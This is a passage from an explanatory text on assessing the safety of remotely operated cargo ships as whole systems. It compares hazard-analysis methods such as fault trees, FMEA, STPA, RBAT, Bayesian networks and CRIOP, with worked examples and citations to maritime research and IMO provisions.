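One argument against requiring time at sea is that an operator needs skills that a year on a bridge does not teach, such as diagnosing a poor link and dividing attention between ships. In the canal experiment, gamers did as well overall as licensed navigators. The requirement would also shrink the pool of recruits when officers are already scarce, and exclude many people with disabilities who could do the work ashore. In the long run, recruits would have nowhere to gain the experience if ships no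 longer carried crews.

Steering a small ferry across a canal is too narrow a test to justify dropping the sea-experience requirement for large cargo ships. But much of the support for that requirement comes from the judgement of seafarers, whose careers are at stake. In a fairer test, experienced officers and people trained only ashore would handle the same emergencies on a simulated cargo ship, along with radio calls and a failing control link.

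Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to require sea experience of masters and of anyone who may have to steer a large ship by hand. A specialist who looks after the communication link needs it less. The requirement should also cover how recent the experience is. Officers renew their certificates every five years, normally by showing recent service at sea, but IMO lets flag states accept remote operating experience instead. A master could qualify at sea, move ashore at 30 and still hold a valid certificate at 60 without having sailed again.

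## Analysing the hazards of ship, link and centre together

A flag state relies heavily on the owner's risk assessment when it approves a remotely operated ship, so it matters which hazards the assessors' method can find. Older methods look for parts that fail. They work well for pumps and power supplies, but accidents also happen when every part works as specified.

### Fault trees and failure tables

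A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to the faults that could cause it. Suppose a ship loses its steering if both of its steering pumps fail or if its rudder jams. Each pump fails on one voyage in 1,000, independently of the other, and the rudder jams on one voyage in 100,000:

- Both pumps fail: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million.
- The rudder jams: 10 in a million.
- Either happens: about 11 in a million.

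A third pump would help very little here, because the rudder accounts for ten of the eleven failures expected in a million voyages. If both pumps run on a single power supply that fails on one voyage in 10,000, the total rises to about 111 in a million, and the power supply becomes the first thing to fix.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the part to the consequence. A team lists the ways each part can fail and scores each failure for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number. A camera that freezes might score 4 × 7 × 8 = 224 and a leaking steering pump 3 × 8 × 2 = 48. The camera is more urgent, mainly because its failure is harder to notice. The scores are the team's judgements, so the risk priority number ranks failures but is not a probability.

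Few methods are better than fault trees where parts have long failure records. However, a part that works as specified is normally left out of both the table and the tree, even if the specification is wrong for the situation. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Neurohr and colleagues argue that the idea applies equally to shore control centres. One of their examples is a display that shows outdated data without an adequate warning.

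### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from control instead of failure. Leveson treats safety as keeping a system within limits, so an accident means that some person or machine exercised the wrong control, or none. For an uncrewed cargo ship that steers itself along a busy one-way traffic lane, the analysis would cover control by the ship itself and by the operator and master ashore.

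The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, damage to the ship, and pollution. From these they derive hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. "The ship has stopped where other vessels do not expect it" is a hazard, although it does no harm in an empty sea. They can turn each hazard into a safety constraint, such as "the ship must not stop in a traffic lane unless nearby vessels know about it".

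The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back.

| Controller | What it controls with | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Procedures, staffing, training | Reports from the master and operators |
| Master | Standing orders, decisions in difficult cases | Alerts, calls from the operator |
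| Operator | Changes of mode, new waypoints, rudder and engine orders | The display, alarms, radio calls |
| Navigation system | Rudder angle and propeller speed | Sensor readings of the ship's movement and surroundings |

The ship is at the bottom of the structure because it is what all the others are meant to control. The link has no row because it makes no decisions, but it can delay or lose messages between the operator and the navigation system. Every controller acts on a model of what it controls, which the operator holds as beliefs and the software as stored data. If that model is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even while following every rule.

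In the third step, the analysts work out how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard categories: the action is not given, is given wrongly, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or lasts too long. The table applies them to the action "operator takes over steering" and lists the two kinds of bad timing and the two kinds of wrong duration separately.

| Unsafe form | A situation in which it is dangerous |
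|---|---|
| Not given | The tracker has dropped a fishing boat ahead, and the operator leaves the steering to the software |
| Wrongly given | The ship is halfway through a correct avoiding turn, and the operator cancels it |
| Too early | The link is still on its slow backup, and the operator starts steering by hand with a long delay |
| Too late | The ship no longer has room to turn clear |
| Stopped too soon | The operator hands back after passing one boat, while the old route leads towards another |
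| Held too long | The operator is still steering by hand when the ship enters an area of poor coverage and the link drops |

Taking over is right in some of these situations and wrong in others, so analysts need the second column to label it safe or unsafe. Each row also produces a constraint. The constraint from the last row is that the operator must return the ship to its automation before the ship reaches an area of poor coverage. The company could write that into its procedures, and the workstation could sound a reminder.

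The fourth step is to find scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action. An operator might fail to take over because the alarm came late, the display looked normal, or the procedures required calling the master first. Analysts also have to consider correct orders that have no effect, such as a takeover command that never reaches the ship.

### An accident in which nothing breaks

Suppose the link drops while the ship is doing 10 knots through fog in the lane. A loaded bulk carrier is one nautical mile behind it at 14 knots, and the officer on the carrier's bridge expects to overtake in about 15 minutes. The numbers are illustrative.

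| Time since the link dropped | In the lane | In the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The ship carries on at 10 knots | The display keeps moving the ship along its last known course, to bridge short gaps in the data |
| 1 minute | The ship begins to stop, as designed | The display still shows 10 knots |
| 4 minutes | The ship lies still | The display still shows 10 knots |
| 5 minutes | The bulk carrier is about 460 metres away | The lost-link alarm sounds, as designed; the displayed position is wrong by about 770 metres |
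| 6 minutes | The bulk carrier hits the ship | The operator is on the phone to the vessel traffic service |

The company had planned for occasional link losses. The ship's designers set a one-minute limit on link loss so that the ship would not sail unsupervised for long. The centre's designers set a five-minute limit because shorter ones had caused false alarms. Each limit is defensible by itself, but nobody compared the two.

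The officer on the bulk carrier must keep clear of the ship it is overtaking, and may well see on radar that the gap is closing too fast. But a radio call to the ship gets no answer, because the ship relays its radio calls to the centre over the link. A ferry alongside leaves the bulk carrier no room to turn, and it cannot stop in time. STPA analysts deliberately assume such bad luck, because a design that is safe only when everyone else reacts well has little margin.

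The operator could not have taken over steering without a link, so the analysts have to look at other control actions. The navigation system's order to stop was given in the wrong place. The operator warned nearby traffic too late, because the operator believed that the ship was still sailing. If the display had greyed out the ship when it began to stop, the vessel traffic service would have had about five minutes to warn the bulk carrier.

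An analyst who looked only at the ship would have found that it stopped correctly. Several remedies are possible. The centre can shorten its time limit to match the ship's. The ship's designers can make it leave the lane before stopping, or make it announce by radio, without waiting for the centre, that it has stopped. The company can make one person responsible for comparing the ship's and the centre's time limits.

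An experienced analyst could also add "operator misled by an old position" to a fault tree, and Neurohr and colleagues point to work that extends fault trees to this kind of problem. The advantage of STPA is that analysts find such cases by working through a list, so they depend less on someone happening to think of them.

### Published analyses of remotely controlled ships

The best-known system-theoretic analysis of a ship with nobody aboard is *System-theoretic approach to safety of remotely-controlled merchant vessel*, by Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2018). They concluded that making such ships safe would require a combination of regulatory, organisational and technical controls.

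Two years later, Wróbel, Gil and Montewka (2020), in *Identifying research directions of a remotely-controlled merchant ship*, reprinted the control structure and listed its connections. There are 40 numbered control actions, or 46 if the lettered subdivisions count separately. They run from IMO and the flag states through classification societies and company managers to the operator, the link, the engine and the rudder. One of them is commercial pressure from cargo agents on the company's managers, which a table of rudder failures would not include.

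The researchers then checked 47 papers, theses and reports from 2012 to 2019 to see which of these connections other people had studied. Every document dealt with the communication between ship and centre, at least in passing. None mentioned company managers passing operating data or suggestions to classification societies. Few considered that an order might reach the engine or rudder without changing the ship's movement. Counting mentions is a crude way to measure knowledge, and the researchers left out their own papers, but the literature clearly neglects the organisational side.

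*Towards the development of a system-theoretic model for safety assessment* (Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, 2018) analyses the hazards of a different ship, one that navigates without direct control from shore. Wróbel, Krata and Montewka summarise the analysis in *Preliminary Results of a System-theoretic Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships’ Safety*, which lists 23 hazards: 15 physical, 5 organisational and 3 environmental. The failure to contain dangerous chemicals or energy appears under two headings, so only 22 are distinct. The organisational hazards include losing contact with the ship and delaying other traffic. The researchers also rated how well existing knowledge supported each proposed safety measure, and found the software measures the most uncertain.

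In a more recent paper, *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed a ship with a small crew aboard. With the help of five experts, they identified 5 types of accident, 5 hazards, 10 control actions and 14 kinds of feedback.

The difference between 23 hazards and 5 mostly reflects how finely each team divided its subject, and does not mean that one ship is safer. Zhang and colleagues put grounding, sinking and fire into a single hazard, while the longer list has separate entries for grounding, flooding and fire. Likewise, many of the 40 numbered actions are sensor readings and reports, which Zhang and colleagues would count as feedback. They also treat the lack of a crew as a hazard in itself, with the constraint that the ship must not be left unmanned. Their ship can meet this constraint, but most of the designs in the other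 studies could not.

Zhang and colleagues also try to explain human errors by tracing them back through the organisation. In their example, an operator sends a collision-avoidance command too late. The immediate error is a lapse in decision-making, which they trace to a cluttered interface and too much information, then to poor simulator training and a failure to monitor the operator's workload, and finally to a company that puts throughput ahead of the centre's design and the management of fatigue. The chain is plausible, and each cause suggests a different remedy. But the example is only an illustration, so it does not show how often late commands have these causes.

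STPA also has practical drawbacks. Montewka, Wróbel and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges, solution proposals and research directions in safety and risk assessment*, note that it is time-consuming, that analysts must decide how much detail is enough, and that the results depend on the analysts' background. Managers who are used to comparing risk figures may find a long list of constraints hard to use. STPA can show that the two time limits conflict, but not whether to fix that conflict before buying a better radar.

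### What 32 experts thought mattered most

*On the Influence of Human Factors on Safety of Remotely-Controlled Merchant Vessels* (Wróbel, Gil and Chae, 2021) is often cited for its finding that the condition of the shore operator and the correction of known problems may matter most for safety. The survey relied entirely on expert opinion.

The researchers used a classification of human error that began in aviation and has a maritime version. It divides the causes of accidents into 21 categories on five levels: external factors (such as gaps in the law), the organisation, supervision, the conditions people work under, and unsafe acts. In an online questionnaire, 32 people with experience of autonomous shipping moved 75 sliders to show how strongly each category on one level influenced each category on the next. The sliders had no numbers, and the researchers converted their positions to a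 scale from 0 to 100. Nineteen respondents were from South Korea and six from Poland.

| Influence | Median rating | Median for all influences between the same two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's condition on mistakes in unfamiliar situations | 57 | 36 |
| Operator's condition on slips and lapses | 53 | 36 |
| Failure to correct a known problem on hardware | 51.5 | 34 |
| Failure to correct a known problem on the operator's condition | 49 | 34 |

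The operator's condition means their physical and mental state, including limits on what they can do. The second factor in the survey is a failure of supervision, in which managers know about a faulty procedure or an unsafe habit and leave it alone. Some later accounts instead describe this factor as the operator's own ability to correct known problems. The remedy is for the company to act on reports, because training operators to solve more problems themselves would not correct this failure.

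The answers varied widely, with a typical standard deviation of about 26 points. With 32 respondents, each average is uncertain by roughly 9 points either way, so the survey can identify a few strong influences but cannot rank those that are close together. Respondents could also use the sliders to indicate that one factor reduced another, but the analysis used only the strength of each influence, not its direction. They rated the effects of factors on one another, not on accidents.

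Wróbel and colleagues also infer that the experts saw the operator's actions as the final and most important barrier against accidents. The medians offer little support for this. The strongest influence overall was the organisation's influence on supervision, with a median of 40, compared with 36 for the influence of working conditions on unsafe acts. The researchers describe the results as opinions and name the small sample as the main limitation.

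### RBAT, Bayesian networks and CRIOP

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which EMSA commissioned for autonomous ships, has 19 steps in five parts. Assessors describe the ship's mission and its automated or remote functions, and allocate each function to people or software. They then list the other systems and roles involved and look for unsafe conditions. They derive the risk level of each scenario from three ratings: how severe the worst outcome would be, how effective the measures against it are, and how often the ship is exposed to the conditions that make it possible.

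RBAT covers the link and treats the centre as part of the ship's defences. Assessors have to work out when operators must intervene and what information they need, taking response time and workload into account. Yet Neurohr and colleagues, who compared 15 methods, mark RBAT as not covering hazards that come from the operator. Both descriptions can be true, because an assessment can count an operator's help as a defence without analysing how the operator might make things worse. Neurohr and colleagues suggest combining RBAT with a method for human factors.

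In the traffic lane accident, loss of the link caused the automatic stop, and the operator who warns other ships depended on the same link to know about the stop. If assessors credited the stop and the operator as two separate defences, RBAT would give too favourable a result. Its ratings are qualitative, so this misjudgement would not show up as an arithmetical error.

A Bayesian network does use probabilities. It is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. In a small example, the link is poor 2% of the time. The alert is late in 50% of cases when the link is poor and in 1% when it is good. The operator takes over too late in 40% of cases after a late alert and in 5% after a prompt one:

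- Chance of a late alert: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.98%.
- Chance of a late takeover: 0.0198 × 0.4 + 0.9802 × 0.05 = 5.7%.

Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If a takeover was late, the chance that the link was poor rises from 2% to about 8%, which would help an investigator decide where to look. Analysts can include the centre, the link and the operator's fatigue in one model, and supplement incomplete records with expert estimates.

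The accuracy of the result depends on the values in the tables. If operators are actually late in 15% of cases after a prompt alert, the chance of a late takeover rises from 5.7% to 15.5%, and the analyst could not detect the error from the network itself. Assuming any single value is also unsafe, because the share of late takeovers in the canal experiment depended heavily on how much time people had.

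Some analysts take error rates from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which comes from nuclear power. According to Zhang and colleagues, *A probabilistic model of human error assessment for autonomous cargo ships* (2020) combined THERP with a Bayesian network. The rates are a reasonable starting point because reactor and ship operators both watch screens for long periods, but reactor operators don't have to deal with a satellite link or fishing boats that change course.

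The Norwegian oil and gas industry has used CRIOP, a method for reviewing control rooms, since the 1990s. Reviewers go through checklists and then work through a few critical scenarios with the people who will use the room. At each event in a scenario, they discuss what the operator would see and want to do, and what could go wrong. The method produces a list of weak points and improvements, but no probabilities.

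Twelve people, including designers, engineers and mariners, tried the scenario part on a prototype centre for the ferry milliAmpere2 in a two-hour online workshop. In the scenario, a half-sunk log lies in the ferry's path, and the ferry stops and notifies the operator. The group found that nobody had defined when the operator should intervene, and that the message appeared in a lower corner of the screen, where it was easy to miss. There was also no plan for what would happen once the ferry had stopped and anchored with passengers aboard. An earlier hazard analysis had not identified these problems. No shore operators took part, because the job did not yet exist.

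Interest in the method has grown as automated ferries have developed. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries*, Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025) applied CRIOP to centres that would manage several vessels with fewer supervisors. They cite the 2023 launch of the autonomous passenger ferry MF Estelle in Stockholm as a reason the need for such centres has become more urgent.

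| Method | Does it cover the centre and the link? | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Both, if the analyst includes them | Failure records or estimates |
| FMEA | Both, mainly their technical failures | Scores from the team |
| STPA | Both, if they are in the control structure | None |
| RBAT | Both, with the operator mainly as a safeguard | Qualitative ratings |
| Bayesian network | Both, if the analyst includes them | Records, experiments or expert estimates |
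| CRIOP | The centre in depth; the link only as the operator experiences it | None |

The "if" in several rows matters in practice. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review of hazard analyses of automated ships in which only the STPA studies explicitly considered communication between ship and centre. Even an STPA will miss the centre if analysts draw its boundary around the ship alone, as any other method would. For a complete system, it makes sense to use STPA early to find the interactions, CRIOP once there are screens to try out, and fault trees for equipment with good failure data.

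### BOAUT and the comparison with crewed ships

The Swedish BOAUT project examined whether a centre ashore could make it possible to assure that autonomous ships operate as safely as crewed ones. According to the University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, the researchers concentrated on ships that leave their planned path. An autonomous ship is supposed to do this when it detects a hazard, but a sensor error or software fault could make it turn into danger, and the two kinds of deviation can look the same at first on a chart ashore.

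The operator may be able to tell them apart using information that the ship lacks, such as a wider view of the traffic. The researchers defined the conditions under which a centre could monitor ships near the coast, and checked them in simulators and real conditions. They then held shadow trials with maritime practitioners. The main result was a safety concept that sets out what a centre can be expected to contribute.

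The University of York states that the project demonstrated how operators can detect and diagnose dangerous deviations in time. Its summary contains no detection rates and no comparison with crewed ships, so it supports the claim that a centre can help, but not that the result is as safe as a crew. The project also left three problems that need more attention:

- Operators could take the blame when automation breaks down, even if they had no meaningful influence on the situation.
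- Operators need ways to help the ship's software with their own insight, short of taking full control.
- Centres need a dependable way to use information from untrusted sources, such as members of the public.

The second problem is directly relevant to the takeover table. An operator who could tell the software about a boat it had missed would avoid most of the dangers of taking over too early, handing back too soon or steering by hand for too long. But a false report from shore could make a ship turn to avoid a boat that does not exist.

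### Missing accident data and error rates

None of these methods can make up for the lack of accident data. Montewka and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that there were no accident databases for autonomous ships, and that records of collisions and groundings of conventional ships were hardly relevant. A few more autonomous ships have entered service since, but most still carry a crew who can step in, so their records are of little use for predicting what would happen without a crew.

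The usual definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequence, can hide this ignorance. Suppose a company has ten minor injuries a year that cost €10,000 each, and expects one collision in 1,000 years that would cost €100 million. Both risks come to €100,000 a year. The first figure is based on a long record, but the second may be a guess, and if collisions are ten times as likely as guessed, the true figure is €1 million. Montewka and colleagues therefore want analysts to report how much they know along with the risk.

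Error rates for shore operators are just as uncertain. In the canal experiment, about 16 people had 60 seconds to take over, and all did so in time. But even if the true rate of late takeovers were as high as 17%, all 16 people would be on time in about one in 20 such experiments. As with the accident rates of whole ships, showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 timely takeovers in a row, under conditions that match real watches.

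Montewka and colleagues found that STPA and quantitative analyses of autonomous ships gave similar results where they could compare them. They suggested that this might be because the analysts had used similar literature and experts. If so, the analyses could also have missed the same hazards, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards, causes and countermeasures that analysts could reuse for each new pairing of ship and centre. It would have prevented a second accident of the same kind in the traffic lane if someone had entered the mismatched time limits after the first. But a database filled by analysts would record only the problems they had thought of, not how often those problems occur. To measure frequency, centres would have to count their alerts, takeovers, late responses and lost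 links, including on the many watches that end without an accident. Wróbel and colleagues warned in the 2021 survey that companies may be unwilling to share such data.

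## Why safety is judged for the whole system, and the limits of doing so

A ship can be safe with one shore control centre and unsafe with another, even if nothing on board changes. Assessors who judge a ship safe therefore have to specify the communication link, the control centre, the people and company running the system, and the conditions under which the judgement holds. They still have to consider the ship's own design, but they do not have to analyse the whole of shipping.

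Maritime regulation has traditionally centred on the vessel. Kasimatis writes in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for DNV, that the Code widens this focus to include the ship, the shore control centre, the link between them and the people at both ends. The case for this wider view depends mainly on whether the same cause can make both the ship and the operator ashore fail.

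### One ship, two centres

Suppose the ship's automation mishandles 10 in every 10,000 encounters, and the flag state accepts no more than 2 uncorrected errors in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative. Centre A has its own radar on the coast, while centre B shows its operators only what the ship's sensors detect.

| | Automation's errors | Errors the operator corrects | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
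| No centre | 10 | 0 | 10 (1 in 1,000) |
| Centre A | 10 | 9 | 1 (1 in 10,000) |
| Centre B | 10 | 5 | 5 (1 in 2,000) |

The ship meets the limit with centre A but not with centre B, although the operators are equally skilled. Half of the automation's errors are bad plans based on a correct picture, and operators at both centres correct 90% of those. The other half come from the sensors, for instance when the ship's radar misses a small boat in rain. Operators at centre A can see the boat on their own radar and again correct 90%. Operators at centre B see the same faulty picture that the software uses, with no boat in it, and correct only 10%.

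More training would do little for centre B. If its operators learned to correct every bad plan, the remaining errors would fall from 5 to 4.5. A second radar would reduce them to 1, but an assessor who examined only the ship would have no reason to suggest it, because the radar would be on the coast.

The chance that both the software and the operator fail is the chance that the software fails, multiplied by the chance that the operator fails when the software has failed. The operator's average performance can be a poor guide to the second probability. Someone who notices 99% of all boats in a simulator may correct only half of the software's errors, because the software tends to miss the boats that are hardest to see. A useful test would therefore give operators the cases the software got wrong.

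Dependence can also leave the ship with better automation in the less safe system. Suppose a second ship makes only 4 errors in 10,000 encounters, all caused by its sensors. With centre B, 3.6 of those errors remain. The first ship makes 10 errors, but with centre A only 1 remains.

Operators can also add errors of their own. If those at centre A spoil 2 of the 9,990 encounters that the software would have handled correctly, the total rises from 1 to 3, which is over the limit. If they spoiled more than 9, the ship would be safer without the centre.

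IMO's definition of a systemic failure allows for such cases, since the failure can come from flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions or dependencies. Safeguards should account for foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, and should consist mainly of independent layers. By that standard, the operator at centre B protects against bad plans but offers little protection against a faulty radar.

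### From coal mines to the bridge

The theory behind this view began with research on coal mining. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) studied miners in Durham, in northern England, after mechanisation. The miners had previously organised their own work in small groups. The new method broke up those groups and the relationships on which output and safety depended. Trist and Bamforth concluded that a company has to design the technology and the organisation of work together.

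In *Socio technical approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace the idea of treating each production unit as a socio-technical system back to that first study. Their own research covered several mining methods at different levels of mechanisation.

On ships, a job often includes work that no job description mentions. An engineer on a small ship may also help with mooring, fight fires and notice a loose hatch while walking around the ship. If the company moves engine monitoring ashore and lists only monitoring as the engineer's work, nobody will take over the other tasks.

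Hutchins applied a similar idea to thinking. On a US Navy ship heading for Seattle in 1980, he recorded 61 engine and helm commands in the last 75 minutes before docking, about one every 74 seconds, and became interested in the navigation team. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he moved the unit of analysis "beyond the skin of the individual person" to that team.

To fix a ship's position near land by the traditional method, some sailors measure the directions (bearings) of landmarks, another records them, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. No single person does the whole calculation, so the result depends on how the team passes information along as well as on each member's skill. Hutchins (1990), in *The technology of team navigation*, also noted that team members' knowledge overlaps. A plotter who has taken bearings, for example, is more likely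 to recognise an implausible one.

A larger team is not necessarily better. Hutchins also simulated groups of simple artificial neural networks and found that more communication did not always improve a group's performance. Members who exchange views too early can settle on one interpretation before each has weighed the evidence. Two operators at centre B who discuss the same faulty picture may therefore become more confident but no more accurate. It would be better for the second operator to check another source before hearing the first one's opinion.

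Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who developed the idea of joint cognitive systems, treated a person and a machine as one unit and asked how well they keep a process under control together. Scoring the software and the operator separately cannot replace this test, because a highly skilled operator using an excellent steering program can still lose control if the program changes mode without the operator noticing.

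In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack. His chapter on shipping considers the wider industry, including commercial pressure, the captain's authority and weak international regulation. Some of the collisions it describes involved ships that would have passed clear of each other if one had not turned.

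Perrow also observed that crews used radar to travel faster in fog, which used up part of the safety it offered. Owners could do the same with a shore centre. If a ship meets 1,000 other vessels a year and mishandles 1 encounter in 1,000, it makes one error a year. Centre A would reduce that to 0.1. If the company then moved the ship to a busier route with 5,000 encounters a year, the figure would rise to 0.5, and the extra traffic would cancel nearly half of the improvement.

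In *A socio-technical perspective on the future Vessel Traffic Services*, Relling, Praetorius and Hareide (2019) connect the later growth of such theories with the disasters of the 1980s, including the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge in 1987. These accidents shifted attention from individual mistakes to organisations.

None of this early work involved a shore control centre, and Perrow's word "inevitable" is too strong to help a designer choose between two centres. The studies give good reason to expect that safety will depend on how people and machines are arranged, but how much it does in a particular centre must be measured.

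### Crewed ships, pilots and traffic services

An uncrewed ship shares the water with people who have not agreed to the risks it may pose. The IMO aims for all ships to coexist safely, and autonomous ships get no privileges over conventional ones.

Officers on crewed ships have to work out what an uncrewed ship is about to do. If its software makes a 20-degree turn in ten small steps instead of one clear turn, the final course is the same, but an officer on another ship may not notice the change in time and may turn towards the same side. The collision regulations already call for course changes large enough for others to see. Software can follow that rule more easily than it can take part in informal arrangements, such as a ferry captain slowing slightly to let another vessel through. Relling and colleagues made the plausible prediction that autonomous ships would be very good at following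 formal rules but poor at this informal exchange of intentions.

An operator ashore can answer a radio call, but any extra delay leaves less room to manoeuvre. Two ships approaching each other at a combined 24 knots close 0.2 nautical miles, or about 370 metres, in 30 seconds. The operator also has to know the software's planned manoeuvre. Promising to pass behind a ferry makes matters worse if the software then steers the ship ahead of it.

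Vessel traffic services face a related problem. Relling and colleagues describe the traffic in an area as a system of systems, in which shipping companies, pilots and the traffic service run their own operations and cooperate partly by choice. A traffic service therefore cannot redesign the ships that enter its waters or fully control their movements. They warn against controlling too little, but also against trying to control too much, which fails because the service lacks the authority. They want traffic services to plan for autonomous ships early, with staff from every level of the organisation, instead of leaving the problem to ship designers.

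For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Securing a human-centered transition at the start of automation projects*, Boers (2025) interviewed surveyors, skippers and traffic service operators in the Port of Rotterdam about plans for an uncrewed vessel to map the harbour bed. The traffic service operators valued predictability. They already experienced overload and feared that the vessel would add to it at peak times.

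Boers proposed using the vessel in busy areas only when there was little traffic. A human skipper would stay in direct contact with the traffic service, because the port had no digital system for the vessel to communicate with it. The interviews record expectations about a vessel not yet in use, in one port, so they cannot show how large the burden would be. They do show that changing the timetable may be a sensible remedy, which an assessment of the vessel's software would be unlikely to identify.

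A digital connection would solve some problems and create others. Traffic services now exchange much of their information over open radio channels, so nearby crews overhear it. If a shore centre sent its ships' intentions over a private data line, those crews would not hear them. A busy centre might also postpone its updates just when traffic is heaviest.

Pilots bring local knowledge, and a pilot who boards also gets an independent view of the ship and the water around it. Read literally, the rule about people on board would require the master of an uncrewed ship to board as well. A pilot who works from shore avoids that problem but may depend on the same cameras and link as the remote operator. If the video froze, both would be looking at the same frozen image, much like two operators at centre B.

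In port, mooring workers may be in a small boat under the ship's stern when an operator hundreds of kilometres away starts a thruster. IMO wants machinery protected against remote starts while authorised people are working on it, but that provision does not cover a boat alongside. Under a broader provision, operators should have enough information and control to take account of third parties during mooring. The company could meet this provision with a camera under the stern and a rule that the operator starts the thruster only after the mooring crew confirms that the boat is clear.

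### People in distress

The master of an uncrewed ship still has to help people in distress. For an ocean rescue, IMO's chapter on the subject sets out four main provisions:

- The ship and its centre need a plan specific to that ship, so that the master can help when the law requires it.
- Any rescue equipment on board should be safe to use whether or not there is a crew.
- The ship should be able to accommodate survivors safely until they reach a place of safety.
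- Survivors need information, a way to contact the centre and access to the safety arrangements on board.

There are no figures for how many survivors the ship should take or how long they might stay. Getting them aboard may be the hardest part. A cold or injured person may be unable to climb a ladder or fasten a sling, and an uncrewed ship has nobody to go down and help. The ship could still report the survivors' position, keep a camera and a light on them, and shelter a life raft from the wind. It is unclear whether that would be enough in a particular case, and Kasimatis includes search and rescue among the areas with important open questions.

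The provision on accommodation reduces the saving from leaving out crew facilities, because survivors need a warm space, water and probably a toilet. A simple shelter costs less than cabins for a permanent crew, so some of the saving would remain.

Widespread use of uncrewed ships could delay rescues at sea even if every owner complied with the Code. Suppose ships pass a remote stretch of ocean at random, one every six hours on average. If half of them are uncrewed and cannot lift an exhausted person from the water, the average wait for a suitable ship doubles to 12 hours. Any resulting deaths would not appear in the uncrewed ships' safety records, because those ships had no accidents.

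IMO's opening provision on risk assessment lists risks to persons on board, to the environment and to the ship's own safety, but not risks to people on other ships or in the water. Later provisions on fallback states do include other ships and human life in general. Because the opening provision makes harm to outsiders easy to overlook, a company should put it on its list of losses from the start.

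### Objections to the wider view

If safety depends on ferry captains, traffic services and how work is organised, a surveyor may reasonably ask where the inspection ends. Relling and colleagues acknowledge that the connections between a traffic service and its surroundings could be infinite, so analysts have to limit what they assess. They add that methods for analysing whole systems often need detailed data, which designers lack early in a project.

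However, a certificate does not have to cover everything that can influence a ship. A company can state the traffic density, weather and outside help that its approval assumes, just as engineers state the highest flood that a bridge can withstand. This limits what the approval must cover, but the approval is only as reliable as those assumptions.

A second objection is that approving every combination of ship and centre from scratch would be wasteful. Ten ships that can each use the same three centres make 30 pairs. If a full assessment takes 40 working days, assessing every pair would take 1,200 days. If each ship and each centre instead had one 30-day assessment, and each pair had a five-day check, the total would be 13 × 30 + 30 × 5 = 540 days, less than half as much.

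Neurohr and colleagues, a German research team, want to make this kind of reuse possible. They say existing methods centre on the ship and treat remote control as one of its functions. Their alternative starts from a generic model of a ship and one control station, with defined interfaces between ship and shore. The station consists of data communication software, a human-machine interface and a human operator.

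Analysts would examine a real pair in a particular situation, such as a takeover at a port entrance, then remove the details specific to that pair and store the hazards, causes and remedies in the proposed database. The next team would start from those entries and add its own. Neurohr and colleagues expect this to make certification more efficient, but they have published a concept and have not measured whether it does.

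Reuse works best if each side states what it provides and what it needs. A ship's manufacturer could guarantee a time stamp on every image and four minutes' warning before the ship needs help. A centre could guarantee that an operator responds within one minute in 99% of cases. Comparing these statements would show, without a sea trial, that a ship that needs an answer within 30 seconds is incompatible with that centre. Listing the time limits for a lost link would also have revealed the mismatch in the traffic lane accident.

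But an interface document includes only the dependencies that its writers thought of. A ship and a centre may both comply with it and still use charts from the same supplier that omit the same rock. Separate approvals can therefore reduce the work of assessing each pair of ship and centre, but cannot eliminate it. IMO's surveys of the ship and the centre cover their compatibility, which is a sensible compromise.

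A company may also want approval for a single function. IMO allows a risk assessment of the whole ship, of individual functions or of both, provided that an assessment of one function considers and mitigates the consequences for the others. This suits the function-by-function automation that Kasimatis expects. For example, a company that moves engine monitoring ashore does not need to repeat every test of the collision-avoidance cameras, but it should check whether the planner still receives warning of a loss of engine power and who will now help to fight a fire.

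The weakness of this provision is the word "functions". The new task may take the operator's attention from another ship, and attention to that ship is not a function of the ship under assessment. The company should still consider the effect on the other ship, even though the provision does not explicitly say so.

An assessor would still have to consider the control centre even if owners built a ship that was safe enough with no help from shore. Such a ship would be an improvement because it would depend less on its link, and the assessor would not need to rely on the operator's corrections. But operators could still make the ship less safe, as they did at centre A when they spoiled good decisions, and an intruder at the centre could send harmful orders. The assessor could leave out the centre only if it had no means of influencing the ship, but then the master ashore could not intervene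 either.

The most troubling objection is that judging the whole system makes it easy for everyone involved to avoid responsibility by saying "the system failed". After a collision while centre B was on duty, the software supplier could blame the rain, the operator could blame the picture from the ship, and the company could point out that the flag state had approved everything.

But a narrower analysis would not necessarily be fairer. It would probably stop at the operator, who was the last person able to prevent the collision but had little chance of doing so. A wider analysis would also show that the company chose to operate without an independent radar. To keep responsibility clear, the company can analyse broadly and then name one owner for each safeguard and assumption. If the approval assumes that a coastal radar works, someone must have the duty to check it and the authority to stop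 the ship if it fails. This settles who has to act but leaves open who should pay. Kasimatis lists the practical division of responsibility between ship, master and centre as another open question.

### Where to draw the boundary

A usable rule has to tell the company what to include, and also what it can leave out:

1. **Include** anything that could change the verdict and that the company can change or control by contract.
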